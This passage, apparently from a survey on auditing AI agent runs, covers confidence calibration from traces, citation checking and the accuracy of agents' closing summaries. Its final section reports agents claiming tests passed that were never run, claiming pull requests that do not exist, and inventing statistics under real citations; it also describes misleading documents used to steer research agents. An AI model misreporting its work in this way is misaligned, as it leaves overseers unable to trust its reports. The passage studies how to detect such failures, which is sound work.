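where *u_t* is the uncertainty of step *t*, and the weight *w_t* depends on the agent's situation and on what has happened so far. Hesitation over a growth rate could then count for more than hesitation over a search term. Learning the weights takes extra data. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, point out that the learned version needs labels for the agent's situation, which ordinary benchmark traces do not contain.

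UProp, which Duan and colleagues also introduced in 2025, deals with uncertainty that a step inherits, such as the doubt about the growth rate behind the calculator's input. It treats the run as a chain of decisions and splits the uncertainty between them:

*I*(*θ*; *a₁, …, a_T* | *s₀*) = Σ *I*(*θ*; *a_t* | *h_{t−1}*)

Here *θ* is whatever the model does not know, *h_{t−1}* is the history before step *t*, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing would reduce uncertainty about another. UProp estimates each term by sampling alternative paths and comparing the model's actions along them. In the heat-pump run, some paths would assume 5% growth and others 20%. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the answer would come from the growth rate.

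An auditor using UProp therefore has to sample new paths as well as read the existing trace. Like semantic entropy, the method misses a guess that the model makes every time.

Nobody appears to have compared SAUP and UProp directly with the fitted model of Zhang and colleagues, who left both methods out because no open-source implementations were available. Lin and colleagues left out all three methods.

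### Turning a trace into 48 features

Zhang and colleagues do not choose a combining rule in advance. They summarise the trace in 48 numbers and let a model learn which ones predict success. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, starts by recording the probability of each token that the agent writes, along with those of the leading alternatives. For each step it then calculates the average confidence and four measures of how confidence varies among the step's tokens:

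- **Entropy** is higher when confidence is spread evenly over many tokens.
- **Concentration** is the highest token confidence divided by the average.
- **Spread** is the standard deviation divided by the average.
- **Skewness** measures whether the unusual tokens are mostly low or mostly high.

The 48 features describe these quantities across the run.

| Group | Number of features | What they measure | Example |
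|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Changes in confidence, mostly from one step to the next | The largest drop between two steps |
| Position | 14 | The first and last steps | Average confidence in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | The average and variation of the step measures | Average spread over all steps |
| Structure | 5 | The length and shape of the run | Number of steps |

Four of the 48 features are exact duplicates by the paper's definitions, because "spread" and "volatility" share a formula. The entropy features also depend heavily on step length. If all *n* tokens in a step have similar confidence, the entropy is about ln *n*, so a step of 200 tokens gets about 5.3 and a step of 20 gets about 3.0, however confident the agent was. Average entropy ranked among the five most important features more often than any other feature, and variation in the number of tokens per step tied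 for most often ranking first. The model that estimates confidence may therefore be relying largely on how long the agent's steps are.

The model itself is a logistic regression:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w₁x₁* + … + *w₄₈x₄₈* + *b*))

This is Platt scaling with 48 input features instead of one. Fitting so many weights to a few hundred runs could capture chance patterns in the data, so Zhang and colleagues penalise large weights. One version keeps all the features, while a reduced version sets many weights to exactly zero and keeps between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

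The agent wrote its actions as short Python programs and could search the web. Zhang and colleagues collected 500 runs on each of six benchmarks, 448 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 165 on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that often need several tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each run a success or failure by comparing its answer with the correct one. Its labels matched those of human experts on 90–95% of the runs the experts checked. All results come from cross-validation, so the confidence model never scored a run it was trained on.

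### How well the fitted model predicts success

The paper reports the Brier score as well as ECE and AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. In the earlier example of 100 runs, 42 of the 60 runs rated 90% succeeded, as did 18 of the 40 rated 50%, so the Brier score is (42 × 0.1² + 18 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.25.

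Giving every run the base rate of 60% yields a slightly better Brier score of 0.24. A constant score equal to the base rate *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 0.25. Correcting the two ratings to 70% and 45% yields 0.225, because the scores are then calibrated and still separate the groups.

The table compares the reduced version of the fitted model with two simpler methods on three benchmarks. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. The rescaled method adjusts the average token confidence of the last step by temperature scaling, which fits a single number to known outcomes.

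| Benchmark | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| SimpleQA | Last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| SimpleQA | Fitted model | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| GPQA | Last step, rescaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| GPQA | Fitted model | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
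| Humanity's Last Exam | Last step, rescaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fitted model | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, the fitted model helps mainly by separating successes from failures better. Across all eight benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 0.644 to 0.816, with the highest value on competition mathematics. That is clearly better than guessing, though many failures would still get higher scores than successes.

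The most dramatic result, the drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam, is less impressive than it looks, because a constant score of 10% would have matched the fitted model's Brier score. The baselines' figures imply that the agent answered about 10% of these questions correctly. Without rescaling, the last-step method had an ECE of 0.686 and a Brier score of 0.561. Subtracting the square of that ECE from the Brier score leaves about 0.09, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a base rate of 10%.

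The rescaled method also could not have been well calibrated here. Temperature scaling can lower a confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below it, so if 10% of runs succeed, a gap of about 40 points remains. Platt scaling adds a constant, which would have removed most of that gap, so it would have been a fairer baseline.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent working on a GAIA task had to find a length in metres on an aquarium's website. It answered 1.3, but the correct figure was 1.8. The last step's confidence was 0.927, and the fitted model lowered it to 0.276. The paper also describes a wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam whose score fell from 0.973 to 0.052, but almost any answer to that exam deserves a low score.

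When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, the AUROC rose to 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. They take this as evidence that the groups of features complement each other, but part of the increase probably comes from mixing very hard questions with much easier ones, since a model can then do well by recognising which benchmark a run came from. The five structure features, which only count steps and tokens, reached 0.783 by themselves. An operator whose agent handles one kind of task should expect results closer to those for single benchmarks.

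### Tasks the model was not fitted to

To test whether an operator could fit the model once and use it everywhere, Zhang and colleagues fitted it on some benchmarks and applied it unchanged to another. HotpotQA has questions that combine facts from several pages, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions. The last two columns give the results of fitting on the target benchmark itself.

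| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | AUROC | ECE, fitted on target | AUROC, fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.689 | 0.055 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.645 | 0.031 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.647 | 0.142 | 0.686 |

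The model transferred well between similar tasks. When fitted on MMLU-Pro and applied to Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked the runs as well as a model fitted on that exam, but its probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points. This is probably because it had learned the success rate of a much easier test. An operator could keep the ranking and correct the probabilities with a modest number of labelled runs.

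For GAIA, the paper emphasises that the model fitted on the other seven benchmarks had the lowest ECE. But its AUROC was lower than that of a model fitted only on GAIA runs, and its Brier score was 0.245, while always predicting the base rate would have scored 0.25 at worst. The general model was therefore reasonably calibrated but not very informative on the benchmark that most resembles an agent's real work.

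### Which methods hold up on other agent runs

Most of those benchmarks ask questions with short answers. Bouchard and Chauhan tested methods on runs in which the agent has to change something, such as a booking. They used BFCL-v4 and the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, both of which test tool use over several turns. Five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, each attempted every task once for the methods to score and three more times for comparison. None of the methods was trained on labelled runs.

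| Method | Extra work per run | Average of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Combine token probabilities across turns | None, if the probabilities are available | 0.628 |
| Ask the model to assess its own trace | One model call | 0.691 |
| Repeat the run and compare which tools the agent used | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Repeat the run and compare the final messages | Three runs and a small language model | 0.603 |
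| Repeat the run and have another model compare the outcomes | Three runs and three model calls | 0.686 |

The last column averages the results of each method's best variant for each model and set of tasks. This makes methods with many variants look better than they would in practice, because an operator would not know in advance which variant to choose. Token probabilities had at least twelve variants and still came second to last, whereas the comparison of outcomes had only one.

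No rule for combining token probabilities across turns worked everywhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. For GPT-4o mini, taking the least confident turn worked well on retail tasks but backfired on telecom tasks. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Weighted rules inspired by SAUP did no better, with the best averaging 0.434 on τ²-bench. These rules did not fully reproduce SAUP, so this is only weak evidence against SAUP itself.

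Comparing repeated runs worked better, but it depends on the agent succeeding reasonably often. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of telecom tasks, and comparing outcomes on those tasks had an AUROC of 0.342. Most of the runs failed, many in the same way, so runs that agreed were more likely to have failed. Asking the model whether its own run had succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.85 on the same tasks. The pattern reversed on airline tasks, where comparing outcomes reached 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B and self-assessment reached 0.36.

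Both cases involve only about a dozen successes or failures, so the exact figures are unreliable. Bouchard and Chauhan report that the uncertainty was typically about ±0.10 even for larger groups, and they treat the rankings within each group as descriptive.

Lin and colleagues compared an agent's stated confidence in the final outcome with the product of its step confidences and with a baseline that used only the number of steps elapsed. Each figure in the table is an AUROC computed over all steps at which the agent gave an estimate.

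| Task and model | Stated confidence | Product of steps | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

Llama's stated confidence was misleading because it stayed high late in the run, when most of the runs still going were failing ones. Rescaling brought the ECE below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every run the same score, which left the AUROC at 0.498. An auditor who takes one score per finished run could get different results, because these figures count an estimate from every step and so give long runs more weight.

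Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B on the same HotpotQA questions (72% compared with 66%), but the calibration error of its stated confidence was about twice as high, at 0.248. Its confidence still ranked runs better than the step number, whose AUROC was 0.495 for these short runs.

Lin and colleagues also tried a baseline that knew the total length of the run. They rule it out for monitoring because a run's length is unknown until it ends, but an auditor of finished runs knows it. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Length and position together had an AUROC of 0.645, higher than either of the agent's own signals. Some of this is trivial, since a run that reaches the limit may have no answer to audit. Still, a method for scoring finished runs should have to beat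 this baseline, which takes almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues do not include it in their main comparisons.

### Access, labels and cost

Not every model provides token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues used ones that do, such as GPT-4.1 and several open-weight models. Bouchard and Chauhan had their agents write tool calls as ordinary text so that the probabilities would be visible for every model. An operator has to save the probabilities during the run if the model is closed, but can also recalculate them afterward by feeding the trace back through the model if it is open-weight.

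Once the probabilities are available, scoring a run takes very little time. Zhang and colleagues extracted the features from a trace of 2,000 tokens in less than 10 milliseconds and scored it in less than one. Finding out which past runs succeeded takes much more work. In their tests with sets of 100 to 400 labelled runs from SimpleQA, logistic regression had lower and steadier errors than neural networks and other more flexible models. A few hundred labelled runs may therefore be enough to fit the model, if they resemble the runs it will score. Checking that the model works also requires labelled runs, and with a set as small as the 50 airline tasks, an operator could easily mistake a useless score for a good one.

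Repeated sampling needs no labels, but three extra runs roughly quadruple the cost. The model that compared the outcomes added only $0.002 per task. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a cheaper version that keeps the trace fixed and resamples only the next action, but its AUROC on airline tasks was at most 0.588. Repeating a run can also be impossible or unsafe outside a test environment, for example when the agent has sent an email or cancelled a booking.

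### Mistakes that the agent repairs

Multiplying step confidences assumes that any wrong step makes the final answer wrong, but agents often notice and fix mistakes. Suppose an agent misspells a field in a database query, gets an error message and corrects the query. The final answer may be sound, although the trace contains a doubtful step and is longer than necessary. Confidence estimates based on the product, the least confident step or the length of the run would all be lower because of the corrected mistake.

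Ignoring repaired mistakes would not be safe either. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about a third of the way through the affected runs, with an average stated confidence of 86% in that action. In 60% of those runs, it later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of them succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps used to undo the damage. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 63% and 8%.

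A looser step limit might have saved more of these runs. For a research agent, it matters more whether the answer still relies on the mistake. Token probabilities can look the same for a corrected query that no longer affects the answer and a guessed growth rate that still does. An auditor has to follow the claim back through the trace to tell them apart.

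## Confident answers that rest on weak evidence

An audit based on confidence scores can miss poorly supported answers, because a model can be confident even when its evidence is weak. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, examined thousands of wrong answers that models gave after using tools. The models nearly always stayed confident, even when the tool output contradicted the answer or was unrelated to it.

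### An audit of 5,725 wrong answers

Three open-weight models with up to about 30 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of science, general knowledge and calculation. They could run Python code and search a collection of Wikipedia text, with up to five tool calls per run. Their instructions were not to guess and to verify facts and calculations with the tools.

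GPT-5 then labelled 13,390 traces by how the tool evidence related to the model's final answer. Its input was the question, the options, the answer, the tool calls and outputs, and the model's text from before and after it used the tools. The label was "supportive" if the evidence appeared to back the answer, "contradictory" if it conflicted with it, and "irrelevant" if it had no bearing on it. A fourth label covered everything else.

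The researchers measured confidence separately by having the model choose an option letter as a single token, without further reasoning, and recording the probability it gave each letter. A wrong answer counted as confident if its letter had a probability of at least 0.8.

| Evidence label | Wrong traces | Share of all wrong traces | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 2,098 | 36.6% | – |
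| Contradictory | 1,964 | 34.3% | 1,945 (99.0%) |
| Irrelevant | 1,550 | 27.1% | 1,507 (97.2%) |
| Other | 113 | 2.0% | – |

Together, the contradictory and irrelevant labels cover 3,514 wrong traces. In 3,452 of them (98.2%), the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8. An audit that flagged only answers with a probability below 0.8 would have caught 62 of these traces.

A model can also be confidently wrong after a tool returns correct output. One multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Before using a tool, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to the right option, which included both the number 98,770 and an equivalent formula. A Python calculation confirmed that both were correct. The model then switched to an option with only the number, on the grounds that a single value was more direct, and gave that wrong option a probability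 of 0.99.

Zhao and colleagues offer a simple model of how weak evidence can lead to such confidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right answer. Each time the model takes in evidence,

new log-odds = (1 − *λ*)*η* + *λν*

where *η* is the log-odds before, *ν* is the level that the evidence points to, and *λ* is the weight that the evidence gets. Suppose the model is 95% sure of the right answer, while the evidence points to only 20% and gets half the weight. The probability of the right answer falls to 69%, then to 42%, 30%, 25% and 22%. The model goes through a stage of real doubt but ends up 78% sure that the right answer is wrong. An auditor who looks only at the final confidence misses the doubt in between.

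### What the 98% depends on

People labelled the evidence in a separate sample of 100 wrong traces. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the four labels are clear enough for people to apply consistently. GPT-5 matched the majority label on 72 of the 100 traces, with a kappa of 0.51, so the shares in the table are rough.

The 98.2% is less sensitive to these mistakes because the confidence figures don't come from GPT-5. If 28% of the 3,514 traces actually had supportive evidence, and the models were confident in all of those, about 2,530 traces would remain. Of these, 62 would have lower confidence, so the share of confident wrong answers would still be 97.5%. GPT-5 may also have labelled some poor evidence as supportive, and the paper gives no confidence figures for the traces with that label.

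The way confidence was measured is a bigger reason for caution, because a model that has already written its answer may give the same letter a high probability simply by repeating it. In another audit, three experts read 240 wrong traces and judged only 45.4% of them confidently wrong. The share was about half among traces where the model had absorbed contradictory evidence or treated irrelevant evidence as support. The experts knew the right answers and worked from a different sample, so their judgments are not directly comparable with the probabilities. Still, the two results suggest that a careful reader would notice more doubt than the probabilities show, but would still judge many wrong answers to be confident.

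The probabilities still have some use for ranking answers. Zhao and colleagues also ran the models without tools and compared pairs of runs on the same question. When the two answers differed and one was right, the answer with the more concentrated probabilities was correct in 59% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator could therefore repeat a run without tools and treat a disagreement as a warning, although in more than 40% of the disagreements both answers were wrong.

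The study did not include web-search agents, and larger models may behave differently. But a high score can accompany evidence that contradicts the answer, so an auditor has to check the evidence itself.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

In another invented run, a buyer asks an agent about a company that makes heat pumps. The agent can open web pages, search a database of product recalls and look up companies in an official register. The register returns only a company's name, address, registration date and directors. The agent answers, with a citation for each point, that the company registered in 2009, sold 40,000 heat pumps in 2025 and had revenue of €210 million that year. It adds that 0.8% of the pumps are defective and that the company has had no recalls.

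The auditor first splits the answer into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own. Each claim must keep its conditions, so "revenue of €210 million that year" becomes "revenue of €210 million in 2025". The auditor also works out which citation belongs to which claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, use an ordinary program for this. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. This rule fits how models often cite, but it can also tie a source to a sentence that the agent never meant it to support.

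Next, the auditor finds the passage or tool output behind each claim. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, take the page text from the trace instead of downloading the page again, which avoids paywalls and later edits. They discard any cited web address that the agent never retrieved. When their judge, a language model, quotes a supporting passage, a program checks that the words appear in the source. If a claim cites a tool, the auditor can also compare it with the fields the tool returns. The company register has no field for defects, so it could not have supplied the 0.8%.

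The auditor then judges whether the record supports the claim. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to preserve dates, scale and qualifications, and to call support partial if a source covers only one component of a claim. The judge must not treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction. Partial support was more common than full support in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which checked 3,342 genuine citations in DeepSeek-V4's answers to biomedical questions. Its main judge found full support for 41% and partial support for 46%, but it read only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may have supported more.

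Finally, the auditor counts independent sources. A magazine article that repeats a press release adds no new evidence. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of sources that covers every supported statement, which shows when a long source list includes sources that add little support. But the calculation treats any second source for a fact as unnecessary, even if it independently confirms the fact. To tell confirmation from copying, the auditor has to find out where each source got its information.

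| Claim | Cited record | What the record contains | Verdict | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in 2009 | Company register | Registration date of 14 May 2009 | Supported | 1 |
| Sold 40,000 heat pumps in 2025 | Press release and trade magazine | 40,000 "sold or ordered" in the release, repeated in the magazine | Partly supported | 1 |
| Revenue of €210 million in 2025 | Annual report | €210 million for 2024 and no figure for 2025 | Unsupported | 0 |
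| Defect rate of 0.8% | Company register | No field for defects | Unsupported, because the tool could not have returned it | 0 |
| No recalls | Recall database | The first 20 of 63 recalls of heat pumps, none from this company | Undecided | 0 |

The defect rate may still be correct despite the verdict, so the auditor should search the rest of the trace for it. If another page the agent opened contains the 0.8%, the agent only cited the wrong record. If no record contains it, the agent either remembered it from training or made it up.

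The claim about recalls is harder because it asserts that something does not exist. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes software for data-analysis agents that applies a useful rule. If an agent filters a table for "United States", the software rejects the filter as matching nothing only if it has a complete list of the column's values, not just a partial preview, and the phrase is not on that list. By the same rule, supporting the recall claim requires checking all 63 results.

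### How many claims fail the check?

Several teams have applied such checks to deep-research agents, which search many web pages and write long reports with citations. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked public systems 303 questions and used GPT-5 to compare the statements in the answers with the listed sources. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions. Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source systems that each divide the work among several agents.

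*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026), the newest of these audits, ran 16 models on 100 web-search tasks. Its judge opened only the pages the agent had cited and checked whether they showed that each item in the answer met the task's requirements. If the judge could not reach the pages, the item counted as unverifiable instead of incorrect.

| Audit | What the judge checked | Share that failed | Comparison with people |
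|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Relevant statements from five deep-research agents | 12.5% to 97.5% | Correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited statements from 11 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 23% to 61% | Manual review of 50–100 judgements |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that needed a citation, from three systems | 41% to 93% | Same label on 76% of 50 sentences |
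| Liu, Li and Tan | 7,685 answer items from 16 models | 44% overall | Same label on 94.5% of 946 items |

These failure rates measure different things. An item could fail in *LongSearchEval* for breaking a condition of the task, even if the cited page contained every fact in the item. Hirsch and colleagues counted a true sentence as a failure if it needed a citation and had none.

The 97.5% for Perplexity's agent needs particular caution. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, or three to four per answer. Yet only 2.5% of its relevant statements had any support, which is about one supported statement for every six answers. These figures are hard to reconcile unless nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge classified as irrelevant to the question. Also, about 15% of the web addresses in the study were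 unreadable, so a claim that relied entirely on one of those pages could have counted as unsupported.

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. For 11 models, Onweller and colleagues found that at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, though longer searches may also lead agents to make more detailed claims that are harder to support.

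The type of error matters as much as the error rate. In AI-Q, the best of the three systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, about 31% of the errors were claims that the agent's input did not support, and most of the others were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, and it often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Better citations would fix many of AI-Q's errors, but in TrajectoryKit they would only help readers see that the statistics are not in the cited sources.

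### How often is the judge wrong?

The judge in *LongSearchEval* agreed with the main human reviewer about as often as a second reviewer did (94.5% compared with 93.0%, with the second figure based on a smaller sample). The judge's task was relatively well defined because each item had explicit requirements. The reviewers also kept the software's division of answers into items, so the comparison doesn't measure mistakes in that division.

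Agreement between automated judges and people tends to be lower for claims in long reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and agreed with the automated judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. Agreement rose to 75% without the claims from one system, which the researchers had found confusing. If other judges are similarly lenient, the published failure rates may be too low.

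An overall rate can look reliable even when the individual verdicts are not. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) had two automated judges score the same 9,226 cited claims. One found support for 51% and the other for 52%, but they disagreed on a quarter of the claims. The overall rates may be good enough for comparing two agents, but the disagreement is a problem for an operator deciding which sentences to remove from a report.

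Judges also detect faulty claims more reliably than they identify the type of fault. *GANDR* (2026), an auditing tool for legal answers, caught 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were justified. But its choice among four labels matched the annotators' only 45.8% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 88.5% of the time. It labelled 35 claims as miscited, and the annotators agreed with that label for 15 of them. An operator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to open the source, but not rely on the stated type of error.

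### What the check misses

Checking a claim against its cited source won't reveal that the claim is false if the source is false and the agent reports it faithfully. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested deep-research agents with misleading documents and counted the reports that adopted the false conclusion. All the documents written for a task supported the same conclusion, so counting sources would not have helped an auditor who didn't notice their common origin. The study's judge agreed with people on 99.7% of 300 reports, but it had been told which false conclusion to look for, and an auditor of an ordinary run doesn't have that information.

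A single false statement can be enough to mislead a model. Zhao and colleagues took questions where a tool had led a model to abandon a correct, confident answer. They condensed the misleading information to a sentence or two and put it in new prompts for all three models, keeping only cases that the model answered correctly and confidently without it. When the prompt presented the statement as a tool's report, the models switched to a wrong answer in 50% of cases on average. Adding a warning that tools can be wrong reduced this to 19%. An auditor who compared one of these wrong answers with the supposed tool report could find the answer well supported.

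A false claim can also come from another agent. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which a search agent invented a claim, a research agent copied it into its notes, and the main agent put it in the report. The report matched the notes, so an auditor could have caught the invention only by comparing the report with the original web page.

The opposite problem is a true claim that the agent drew from its own knowledge and that the trace may not support. For example, an agent might correctly explain, without a citation, that a heat pump moves heat instead of generating it. *CompareDR* deals with this by giving two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports the claim and one on whether any available evidence does. Additional sources can improve only the second verdict. An auditor that reports both can warn about a bad citation without implying that the claim is false.

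Operators should also be careful about trying to fix unsupported claims by making the agent defer to its tools. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen3-Coder-30B's initial confidence in the right answer with the confidence that models typically had after using a tool in similar cases. When the initial confidence was higher, using the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one 15.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% otherwise. Requiring the agent to always accept tool output could therefore add errors on questions that the model already answers well.

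A claim can match a reliable tool's output exactly and still be wrong if the agent asked the tool for the wrong thing. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero, and found that 405 (69.8%) had returned a normal-looking but incorrect result. In one task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It combined them without matching the ranks, so every entry in one list was paired with every entry in the other. The code ran without an error and produced a table of 25 rows. Comparing the answer with that table would not reveal the mistake, so the auditor also has to compare the tool call with the original question.

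## Audit reports that link each finding to the record

After a long run, an operator usually reads the agent's closing summary of what it did and how the work turned out. The agent generates this summary like any other text, so it can omit or misstate parts of the run. An audit report by another model can have the same faults. One remedy is to link each finding to the trace entries that support it, so the operator can look them up.

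### How accurate are closing summaries?

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The researchers compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message, when a session included them. A language model split the plans and final messages into individual steps and claims. Simple rules then matched claims to log entries, and a model judged the claims that the rules couldn't match.

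On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A low figure was almost inevitable because the method matched each claim to at most one action. The median message had four claims and the median session had 59 actions. Four claims could cover only about 7% of 59 actions, even if one claim was that the agent had edited a dozen files. The agent may also have reported some of its work in earlier messages, which the method did not count.

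In another test, a model saw only the final message and listed the types of action behind it, such as reading or writing files. Its lists matched the logs with an average F1 score of 0.20. A short message also limits this score, because a list of four correct actions out of 59 would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measured the loss more directly by testing what a reader could recover about the state of the work. For both agent models, the reader recovered less from the report of roughly 10,000 characters than from the full context of more than 570,000.

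False claims are more serious than omissions. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, an agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. Another agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log contained no command that would create one.

The study doesn't establish how common such claims are. A human coder checked 99 of the claims that the rules couldn't place and found support in the log for 36. The model had accepted 66, including 37 that the human rejected. The sample deliberately mixed claims that had received different verdicts from the model, so these counts don't give a rate for claims in general. But the disagreements are a good reason not to rely on a model alone to compare claims with the log, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

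One study concluded that an agent's summary drifts towards its plan when the agent departs from that plan. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, then skips the tests but claims all three steps. The plan contains all of the claimed steps and the log contains two thirds of them, so the drift is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Across 2,327 sessions, drift tended to be higher when the agent departed further from its plan (rank correlation 0.55).

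The definition of drift partly explains this. Drift can be positive only if the agent departed from its plan, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains whatever the summary shares with the plan. Departures from the plan also did not help predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

*AgentSWE* (2026) checked final reports by newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that had been asked to build or improve other agents. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four cases, the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all citations resolved, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. An operator can therefore concentrate on claims of success, though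 a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

An auditor that relies on agents' reports can repeat their mistakes. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an auditor had to find where an error had entered a chain of agents. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor was right 26.0% of the time using their reports and 63.9% using the raw documentation. With Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the figures were almost equal, at 63.2% and 63.3%. But when none of the Haiku agents had proposed the correct location, the auditor found it in 8.7% of cases using the reports and 69.4% using the documentation.

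### Following one claim through a graph

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe software that turns a run into a graph, so that a reviewer can start from a claim and work back to its evidence. The graph has three layers:

- **Trace records** are the individual messages, tool calls and outputs, which an ordinary program extracts from the agent's log.
- **Evidence nodes** group closely related records, such as a command and its output. Files, plots and tables have their own evidence nodes.
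- **Workflow nodes** group evidence nodes into phases, such as inspecting files, making changes, checking the result or stating a conclusion.

A language model forms the two upper layers and adds six types of link. The examples in the table come from an invented run in which an agent has to fix a function that reads dates. The agent opens the file, edits it and runs the tests, which all pass. It edits the file again to tidy the code and reports that all tests pass.

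| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | A request or plan sets the context for later work | The user's request frames the first edit |
| Uses | A step takes a file or other resource as input | The first edit uses the original file |
| Informs | Evidence shapes later work | The faulty line informs the first edit |
| Produces | A step creates or changes something | The first edit produces version 1 |
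| Checked by | A later step tests a change or result | Version 1 is checked by the test run |
| Supports | Evidence justifies a claim or decision | The test run supports "all tests pass" |

The links that matter for the claim form two paths:

- First edit → *produces* → version 1 → *checked by* → test run → *supports* → "all tests pass"
- Second edit → *produces* → version 2 → *checked by* → nothing

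A reviewer who works back from the claim reaches the test run and then version 1. The agent delivered version 2, which isn't linked to any test. The raw log contains the same information, but the reviewer would have to notice, perhaps among hundreds of other entries, that an edit came after the last test.

The gap is visible only if the graph has a separate node for each version of the file. LEDGER's model identifies files from the text of commands and outputs, where both versions have the same path. If it creates a single node for them, the test appears to cover both.

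A link can also be missing because the recording software didn't capture a test the agent ran, or because the model that built the graph left the test out. LEDGER keeps the original records and a log of how it built the graph so that a reviewer can look for the cause. LEDGER doesn't yet mark missing support, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work, so the reviewer still has to notice the gap.

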